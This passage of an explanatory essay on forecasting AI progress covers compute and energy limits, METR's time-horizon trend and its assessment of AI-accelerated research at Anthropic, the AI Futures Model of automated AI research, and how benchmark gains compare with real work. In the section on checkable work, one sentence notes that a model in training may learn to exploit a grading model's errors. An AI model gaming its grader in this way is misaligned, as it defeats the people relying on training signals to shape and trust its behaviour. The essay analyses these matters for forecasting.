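Farmer and Lafond's test also helps in choosing which months to fit. Their forecasts improved steadily as they used more history, up to 16 years, the most they tried in their main comparison. This favours METR's long-run trend over the recent one, but progress since 2025 has been closer to the recent trend. AI may be an exception because its pace really did change, or the faster trend may turn out to be a long run of better-than-expected results.

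The way Farmer and Lafond selected their data makes technology look more predictable than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, because the full record showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster partway through the record couldn't have known which technologies to drop, and forecasters today can't know whether AI belongs with the 53 that were kept.

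Forecasting from production instead of the calendar has the same problem. Wright's law says that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasts from Wright's law and from the calendar usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount. The two methods are nearly the same when production grows at a steady rate, but they diverge when that rate changes, as projections by compute and by years did after GPT-4.

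### Transistors and clock speeds

Processor clock speeds rose much more slowly after 2004, though until then their trend had looked about as trustworthy as the trend in transistor density. A typical new high-end personal computer ran at 33 million cycles a second in 1990, and Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion in late 2004, 115 times as fast. At that rate, speeds would have reached about 20 billion by 2009, but desktop processors that year still ran at less than 4 billion. Today's fastest reach about 6 billion in short bursts.

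Transistor density kept rising, from about 1.1 million transistors per square millimetre in the last Pentium 4 designs of 2004 to about 98 million in Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. It doubled every 2.8 years on average, which is slower than the two years of Moore's law but still exponential growth, half a century after Gordon Moore described it.

Curve fitting could not have separated the two in advance, because both had risen steadily for decades and neither had begun to level off. Physics could have. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is proportional to

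*C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is the electrical capacitance, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that when engineers shrink a transistor, they can lower its voltage in proportion. If they make everything 1.4 times smaller, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each can switch 1.4 times as fast, and the chip gives off no more heat per square millimetre than before.

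But voltage could not keep falling, because below about one volt transistors leak too much current when they are supposed to be off. With voltage fixed, the same step of shrinking and speeding up doubles the heat per square millimetre. Between 1990 and 2004, processor voltages fell from 5 volts to about 1.3, while the power of a desktop processor rose from a few watts to more than 100. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, warned that on current trends chips would soon give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor. Someone who followed voltage and heat as well as clock speed could have predicted several years early that clock speeds would stop rising.

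Transistor density did not depend on voltage in the same way. Engineers could fit more transistors on a chip without running them faster, as long as they could print smaller features, and in 2004 those features were still hundreds of atoms wide.

Knowing about a physical limit isn't always enough to predict when a trend will end. In the 1980s many engineers expected that chipmakers would soon be unable to print smaller features with light, but new light sources and lenses let them keep doing so for decades. Forecasters can test a trend by finding what it needs in order to continue, measuring how quickly that is running out, and asking whether anyone has a substitute. For AI, that means looking at the supply of compute, money and training data that longer time horizons depend on.

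## What could slow the trend down or speed it up?

Developers improve models by using more compute and by finding algorithms that need less of it. Limits on electricity, chip production and investment could slow the growth in compute. But AI systems have begun to help find better algorithms, which could speed up progress even if compute grows more slowly.

### How fast the inputs are growing

| Input | Growth per year |
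|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Length of training runs, since 2020 | 1.4 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2 to 4 times |

Most of these rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026. The rate for training runs comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis. The last row is derived from Longterm Wiki, which summarises Epoch AI's research as showing that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 6 to 12 months.

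Each year, spending 3.5 times as much on chips that do 1.5 times as much per dollar gives about five times the compute, so higher spending accounts for most of the growth in compute. Better algorithms bring the yearly increase in effective compute to 10 to 20 times, or 1 to 1.3 orders of magnitude. The Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, so each order of magnitude has corresponded to roughly 11 to 14 points.

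Training compute may recently have grown more slowly than fivefold a year. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 calculations. That is about 23 times GPT-4's total, while fivefold growth every year since GPT-4 would have given 43 times.

Training runs also can't keep getting longer. A developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so runs longer than about nine months aren't worth it. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, increasing training compute fivefold each year would require chips with five times the total computing power, while the world's supply grows 2.5 times a year. The largest run would have to double its share of that supply every year. If it used 3% in 2027, it would need nearly all of it by 2032.

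### The one-off gain from reinforcement learning

Reasoning models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. At first, developers used very little compute for it. Training DeepSeek's R1 took only 18% more compute than training the model it was built on. By July 2025, xAI was saying that Grok 4 had received about as much compute in reinforcement learning as in its initial training.

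A small part of a compute budget can grow very quickly for a while. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on initial training and 1 on reinforcement learning. Raising the reinforcement learning compute a hundredfold only about doubles the total, from 101 to 200. Another hundredfold increase raises the total to 10,100, about 50 times what it was before. If total compute grows fivefold a year, the second increase would take almost two and a half years.

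If this explains the fast progress since 2024, horizons should eventually return to doubling about every seven months, but models would keep their gains. After two years of doubling every three and a half months, horizons would be about ten times as long as they would have been at the older pace. AI would then remain two years ahead of the old schedule.

The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR found a doubling time of 3.6 months. Reinforcement learning may have had more room to grow than outsiders thought, or something else may have replaced it as a source of progress.

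### Power, chips, money and data

In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (calculations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 | 10,000 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 | 50,000 |
| Training data | 2 × 10^30 | 80,000 |
| Delays in moving data between and within chips | 3 × 10^31 | 1,000,000 |

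These are central estimates with wide ranges. For chips, the high estimate is about 50 times the low one. Power is the tightest limit. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach the power limit in early 2029.

Construction may hold developers back sooner. According to Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028. If Hyperion then spent nine months training only one model, with its chips running at 40% of their peak speed, it would perform about 3.5 × 10^28 calculations. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest training run would need nearly three times as many by the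 time Hyperion finished. Developers could make up the difference by training across several sites or using less precise arithmetic, and Epoch AI still expects the trends in compute and cost to continue through 2030.

Money is harder to predict because it depends on what customers will pay. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost $525 billion in five years. Only a company with enormous revenue could pay for that, but revenue has been growing faster than training costs. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in the first part of 2026. Much of that increase comes from Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- or fourfold. Todd leaves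 open whether Anthropic can sustain that pace.

Longterm Wiki reports that Epoch AI expects developers to exhaust the stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can train models on text that models produce, or use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Both methods work best where a computer can check the result, so a shortage of text could slow progress in law or management well before it slowed progress in programming.

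### If compute grows more slowly

In 2025 Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modelled what a slowdown in compute would do to METR's time horizons. They assumed that the horizon depends on compute *C* and algorithmic efficiency *A* in the same way that performance depends on effective compute:

log *h* = *k*(log *C* + log *A*) + constant

They also assumed that researchers need compute to find better algorithms, because they have to run experiments, so that log *A* grows in proportion to log *C*. If it grows *φ* times as fast, then

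growth rate of *h* = *k*(1 + *φ*) × growth rate of *C*

The horizon therefore slows down exactly as much as compute does. Between 2019 and 2025 both grew by three to four times a year, so the multiplier *k*(1 + *φ*) is about 1. This gives the following times for getting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to a working month of 160 hours:

| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Time from 12 hours to 160 |
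|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 7 months | 2.2 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 3.7 years |
| 1.5 times | 20.5 months | 6.4 years |

Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, Whitfill and his colleagues estimated that AI systems would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

The model's weak point is its assumption that algorithms improve in step with compute. Horizons grew faster after 2023, even though growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips fell from about sixfold a year to 2.5-fold. The model could still be right about the long run, but it doesn't account for the possibility that AI systems speed up algorithmic progress by doing part of the research.

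### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that this is happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

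*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the team agreed.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thought the scores of Anthropic's older models might have been too low, or that Anthropic might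 tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If Anthropic had a slow period before late 2025, that would also make the later pace look faster than it is.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. That would fit a pattern in which one-off gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, drove the speed-up at first and AI's help drove it later, though METR's public findings don't establish this. If progress is now twice as fast as before, and would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI's help, AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7.

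Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring had contributed most to the speed-up.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It told METR it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered. But the public has to trust METR on the central estimate, because the benchmark analysis alone is compatible with almost no acceleration.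 Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety work and improving capabilities.

The estimate also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI doing AI research is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

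### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has built a model of how such a speed-up could develop. It works as a loop:

1. A leading company's effective compute determines how capable its AI is.
2. More capable AI can do a larger share of the company's coding.
3. Cheaper coding lets researchers run more experiments, though these also need compute.
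4. AI gradually acquires "research taste", the judgment to choose experiments that will teach researchers the most.
5. More and better experiments improve the algorithms, which raises effective compute once the company has trained a new model with them.

The group's first milestone is Automated Coder, which a company reaches when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The last milestones are AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence.

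Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. A standard way to write this, with *S* for the efficiency of algorithms and *R* for research effort, is

growth rate of *S* = *R* / *S*^*β*

Take *β* = 1, which means that research effort must double every time efficiency doubles, just to keep the pace steady. Suppose the first doubling takes eight months. What happens next depends on how much extra research effort each doubling brings:

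| Research effort after each doubling | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 months | 16 | 32 |
| 1.5 times as much | 8 months | 10.7 | 14.2 |
| Twice as much | 8 months | 8 | 8 |
| 3 times as much | 8 months | 5.3 | 3.6 |

AI speeds up its own progress without additional compute only in the last row. In the second row, AI also helps, but progress still slows.

The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate when Automated Coder would arrive, so its forecast depended heavily on whether those horizons grow superexponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing this assumption, which is just one of the original model's 33 parameters, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and gives a median of about 2032 for AI doing 99% of AI research and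 development.

In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted a new preferred method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Changing his first two estimates gives these dates:

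| Uplift in summer 2026 | Doubling time | Months to an uplift of 20 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | spring 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | late 2027 |
| 2 | 7 months | 30 | early 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 | autumn 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 | spring 2030 |

Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April, and 1.04 is the bottom of a range from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect. These dates span less than three years rather than 21, so the new method is much less fragile. But it relies heavily on what engineers believe about their own speed, and the staff surveys may exaggerate the uplift. Outside data helps only a little. Epoch AI estimated that on 8% of the days contributors to OpenAI's Codex worked in the second quarter of 2026, they produced more than an unaided engineer could in 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats this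 only as an upper limit on the time saved.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The summer update made the group's forecasts slightly earlier again. Its third author, Brendan Halstead, gave Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, both lower than the model's results. All these forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as the technology allows, so the dates would be later if a government or company slowed development.

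Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts from uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave almost the same date. But he chose the parameters for all three, and AI Futures Project admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, so the agreement should reassure him less than it does. The group also expects growth in compute and human labour to slow, so if Automated Coder doesn't arrive within a few years, it could take much longer.

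### Are experiments the bottleneck?

Many researchers doubt that cheaper labour can speed up AI research for long. A researcher who programs an experiment in an hour instead of two days still has to wait for the chips to run it. Once every idea is ready to test, adding more AI researchers only makes the wait for chips longer.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and compute count equally at the start, compute stays fixed, and AI multiplies the amount of research labour:

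| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 times | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research output. If it is 1 or more, additional labour could raise output without limit. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in 2025 from data on four AI companies. They found that labour could easily replace compute in one version of their analysis, but not in another that allowed for experiments growing as fast as the largest models.

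The work researchers do besides coding may be a related bottleneck. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its code per engineer had increased eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, though it said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa calculated that if researchers had spent half their time coding, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only have doubled their output of useful code. An eightfold increase would therefore mean that either the other work is not a strict bottleneck or much of the new code is worth little. Colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the calculation doesn't address compute.

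The usual reply to the compute objection is that AI can choose better experiments as well as run more of them. Lifland's median estimate is that the best researchers' taste in experiments is worth about four times the median researcher's. A company whose AI chose experiments as well as its best people could therefore learn several times as much from the same chips. According to Halstead, early results from P-Zero Research show Claude Opus 5 matching human experts at choosing experiments on tasks with checkable answers.

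Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

The doubled pace doesn't settle the dispute either. If AI has made research about 1.7 times as productive and the elasticity is 1, research labour has roughly tripled, and tripling it again would multiply productivity by about 1.7 again. If the elasticity is 0.5, labour has grown nearly sixfold, and adding more could never raise productivity beyond twice its original level. Progress at three times the old rate, without faster growth in compute, would be strong evidence against an elasticity of 0.5.

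## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

By November 2026, the best models succeeded at least half the time on test tasks that take a person about a working week. That month, OpenAI published data on the jobs its researchers hand to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. The agents finished fewer than half of the jobs that would take a person two to four hours. Many forecasts of faster AI research start from test results, so they depend on what explains this difference.

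### What a test leaves out

Each task in METR's original suite comes with the files it needs, a description of what counts as finished, and a program that checks the result. Programmers rarely have all three in their jobs. Kwa and colleagues listed five differences between the tasks and real work in their 2025 paper, which Witkin quotes at length in the Transformer essay *Against the METR graph*. The tasks can't be very open-ended because they are scored automatically. The model never has to coordinate or compete with anyone, and its environment doesn't change much unless the model acts on it. Few tasks require it to save a scarce resource, and few penalize a single mistake.

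Automatic scoring also passes work that an employer would reject. METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI agents' code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, the set of software repairs. The maintainers would have rejected about half, for reasons such as poor code quality and ignoring the project's conventions, according to *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026).

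The choice of tasks matters too. METR says it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two, so its suite leans towards work on which it expects progress. Outside the suite, the time a task takes a human can be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, price, which ought to reflect the hours a job takes, did not correlate with how often models succeeded. METR also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

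*The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 essay by Marcus and Ernest Davis, takes this objection furthest. GPT-4's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was four minutes, but the essay argues that different sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks could put it at 30 seconds or 20 minutes. This is a good reason not to treat a horizon as a fact about work in general, but it is a weaker objection to the trend, because METR gives old and new models the same tasks.

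### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how far their tasks were from real work. They scored every task that takes a person a minute or longer against 16 "messiness factors", such as whether a mistake is irreversible. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result instead of the famous chart.

The 30% is a level, and it belongs to models released up to early 2025. A forecaster also needs to know whether models improve more slowly on messy work. If horizons on real work are shorter than on tests by a constant factor, real work follows the same trend with a delay:

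| Horizon on real work | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times shorter | 16 months | 8 months |
| 33 times shorter | 35 months | 18 months |
| 100 times shorter | 47 months | 24 months |

Slower progress on real work than on tests would quickly widen the gap between them. If horizons doubled every seven months on real work and every 3.6 months on tests, the ratio of test horizons to real-work horizons would roughly triple every year.

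Early data mostly show models performing at a lower level outside tidy programming tasks but improving about as fast. Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on the messier and tidier halves of their task suite. But even the messier tasks were fairly tidy. None scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, while they estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's 2025 comparison of other fields found that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were far shorter than those for programming but growing about as fast. Self-driving was improving considerably more slowly, so fields don't necessarily progress at the same rate.

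Witkin thinks the trend itself is unreliable. Models may have seen some of the answers in training. He confirmed 35 of the families of related tasks that METR took from HCAST, its main collection, and 21 of them consisted of tasks that were public or had public solutions. The human times are also doubtful, because METR paid people by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so a slow worker could earn more. Specialists might also finish the long tasks much faster than METR's participants did, but the short ones only slightly faster. In that case, the long tasks would be shorter than METR's chart shows, and models would have improved more slowly than it suggests.

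Another of Witkin's criticisms implies a bias in the opposite direction. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, participants spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If that takes five minutes of a ten-minute task and ten minutes of a ten-hour one, excluding it would make the long task 118 times the length of the short one instead of 60 times, which would add almost a full doubling to the growth in horizons. Nobody knows which error is larger. Witkin is right that METR's published intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times, but when ErnestScribbler included it, the doubling time barely changed. Nobody has tested the possible bias from specialists.

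### Experienced developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR also tested AI directly on real work, in a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on open-source projects they knew well. The developers supplied 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

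The trial measured how much AI helps a person rather than what it can finish alone. The conditions were also hard for AI, because people who know their own code work far faster than the outsiders METR times for its horizons. Still, the trial showed that models with test horizons of about an hour could slow skilled developers down, and that developers could think AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

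A follow-up with newer tools began later in 2025. Developers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

Some developers declined to take part in the trial, or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they might have had to do the work without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five and doesn't affect the rest. AI saves a quarter of the total time, but if the developer withholds those five tasks, the trial shows no saving.

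Timing individual tasks was also difficult, because many developers now run several agents at once. A developer might work on three tasks side by side that would each take an hour without AI, and finish them all after 75 minutes. Each task then appears to take 25% longer with AI, even though the developer has done three hours' work in that time. METR is therefore changing the study's design and looking at other evidence, such as records of what coding agents do.

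The change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up is evidence that better models help with real work, but it is not enough to reliably estimate the rate of improvement.

### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

Trials like these still concern programming, where people can usually tell whether the result works. METR's evaluations in 2026 increasingly included research whose quality is harder to judge. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. On a separate, open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. By September, METR (2026) was testing Claude Mythos 5.1 on a task called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report.

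The November update that reported a 3.6-month doubling time also included two tasks meant to require judgment, according to Newsroom America. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR to use in its research. METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful.

In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is probably the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, or LMCA, which METR (2026) had used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. It has more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety that people have already rated, so a researcher can compare a model's ratings with theirs. The comparison depends on the quality of the human ratings, because a model that disagreed with them for a good reason would lose marks.

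Models have improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had judged their work "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". This seems at odds with the finding that none of the designs was useful, but a researcher might well want more than a borderline pass before spending weeks on someone else's idea. The grades are also too coarse to calculate a doubling time, because a model could improve a great deal within one grade or reach the next after a small gain.

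METR's results show that models are worse at work without a checkable answer, but they don't establish Faisal's conclusion that AI is improving "far slower" at it. METR has only a few judgment tasks and, according to Faisal, acknowledges that this makes future progress on them hard to predict.

### Why checkable work comes first

One reason to expect slower progress on judgment is that reinforcement learning requires a grade for every attempt a model makes. Training on 1,000 problems with 64 attempts at each produces 64,000 answers to grade. If a computer can test a piece of code in ten seconds, grading takes 178 hours of computing, or about 11 minutes on 1,000 machines. If an expert needs half an hour to assess each answer, grading takes 32,000 hours, or 16 working years. For a new research direction, it may take months of experiments to learn the right grade.

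Developers can train another model to imitate the expert's grades, so the expert doesn't have to grade every answer. But the grading model will make mistakes, and the model in training may learn to exploit them instead of doing better work.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that tasks vary by degree in how easy they are to check, so the same methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. He also argues that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks. He thinks AI is "just a couple of years behind" on harder-to-check tasks, though he accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

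Todd's estimate is compatible with a very large gap between AI's performance on tests and at real work. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about a hundredfold in two years. Someone who finds AI a hundred times worse at real work than at tests could therefore agree with Todd about when its real work will match today's test results, provided that both improve at the same pace. METR still has too few results to show whether they do. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up but limited the finding to verifiable tasks. One of its main pieces of evidence was a competition to train a small language model efficiently, which a computer can score.

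### Research tasks at OpenAI

The data OpenAI released on 18 November are the best public evidence so far of how well agents do work that wasn't designed as a test. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives a better idea of how often such an intern succeeds.

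OpenAI estimated that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Employees had assigned the tasks, and a task counted as completed if the agent finished it without human help, not if it passed a fixed set of automatic tests. An agent that did most of a task before a researcher had to step in would not meet this standard, although it might have saved the researcher an hour.

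Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. Udinmwen (2026) also reports these figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Both are technical work at the same company, and inference code is software, the field METR's horizons are based on. A horizon measured on other programming tasks would not have predicted the difference.

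The rise from 23% to 46% allows a rough comparison with METR's trend. The odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of 2.85. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so each doubling of a model's horizon multiplies its odds of success on a given task by 1.7 to 2. If the same relation holds at OpenAI, the horizon there doubled 1.5 to 2 times in seven months, or once every 3.6 to 4.6 months.

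On that estimate, the level for real research tasks at OpenAI is far lower than for METR's tests, but the trend is similar. The estimate's weak point is that the tasks in October differed from those in March. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work of the same length, which would hide some progress. Researchers may also learn to describe tasks better and avoid hopeless ones, which would exaggerate progress.

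AI that succeeds less than half the time can still be worth paying for. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. But OpenAI had already cautioned in September that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with measures like these, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### Naam's factors of 33 and 41

Three days after OpenAI's report, the author and investor Ramez Naam used its data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) to argue that tests had badly misled forecasters. He also used data that Google had published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He found that, at 80% success, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

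The benchmark side of this comparison is an inference. Naam matched the companies' models to their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then converted those scores into METR-style horizons. His ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, against benchmark horizons of six to seven hours. (Faisal gives an "adjusted" 16 minutes for OpenAI, which would lower the first ratio from 33 to about 25.)

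He also compares the companies' data with an estimate for the best model available from any company on 1 September. Its 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. This comparison is much less convincing. By METR's usual ratio between 80% and 50% horizons, that estimate implies a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, or roughly three to four working weeks, but reports of METR's November update put it at about one working week. The six or seven hours in the matched comparison imply 25 to 40 hours, which is much closer to the reported figure.

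Even the matched comparison may mix times for people who know a project with times for people who don't. METR times outsiders, and its own staff were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders on a few tasks in code the staff maintained. If OpenAI's two to four hours are the time a researcher who knows the project would need, that difference alone could reduce the factor of 33 to somewhere between 2 and 7.

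The first of three objections Naam addresses is that the index might not be the best measure. His second comparison, with *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, doesn't rely on the index and gives even larger ratios of 111 and 114. But that shows only that the scenario was further from the companies' data. METR's own results are a better answer, because they give about the same result as the index. Dividing a 50% horizon of one working week by four to six gives an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, so replacing the index would not close the gap.

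Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of both companies. Naam points out that Anthropic has not published comparable data, and calls it irresponsible that the company made METR redact the most compelling evidence of its progress. On public benchmarks, Anthropic leads in software engineering by only a few points on the index, or a few months of progress at the recent pace. That lead is too small to make up for a factor of 33, though Anthropic's unreleased models could be further ahead. METR, which saw the redacted evidence, says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

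The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make an idea work that cannot work, or forget to give it access to a file. METR's suite has fewer such tasks, because people have completed most of the ones it timed. A few impossible jobs have a surprisingly large effect on an 80% horizon. Take the imaginary model with a 10-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 from METR's formula, and suppose that a fixed share of jobs of every length can't be done:

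| Share of jobs that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 7.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| 15% | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 20% | 5.5 hours | none |

If 15% of jobs are impossible, the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, even though the model is no worse. If 20% are impossible, the model can't reach 80% success on jobs of any length, and even a perfect model would only just do so.

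The same effect weakens Naam's claim that the gap is widening. He found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. But if researchers became more ambitious and the share of impossible jobs rose from 10% to 15%, the change would cancel more than one doubling of the model's ability. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. At METR's pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, test horizons would have grown only 2.2-fold in four months, so the gap could have tripled only if OpenAI's horizon had shrunk. It grew, so at least part of the widening must come from forecasts that rise faster than METR's measurements.

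OpenAI and Google could find out how many jobs are impossible by giving their own researchers a random sample of the failed ones. If the researchers completed nearly all of them in the expected time, most of Naam's gap would be a real difference in ability.

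## How have earlier projections turned out?

Enough AI forecasts have reached their target dates to compare them with what happened. Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated benchmark scores. Several from early 2025, when reasoning models had raised expectations, were too high, and some from 2026 have been too low again.

### Four surprises from a 2022 tournament

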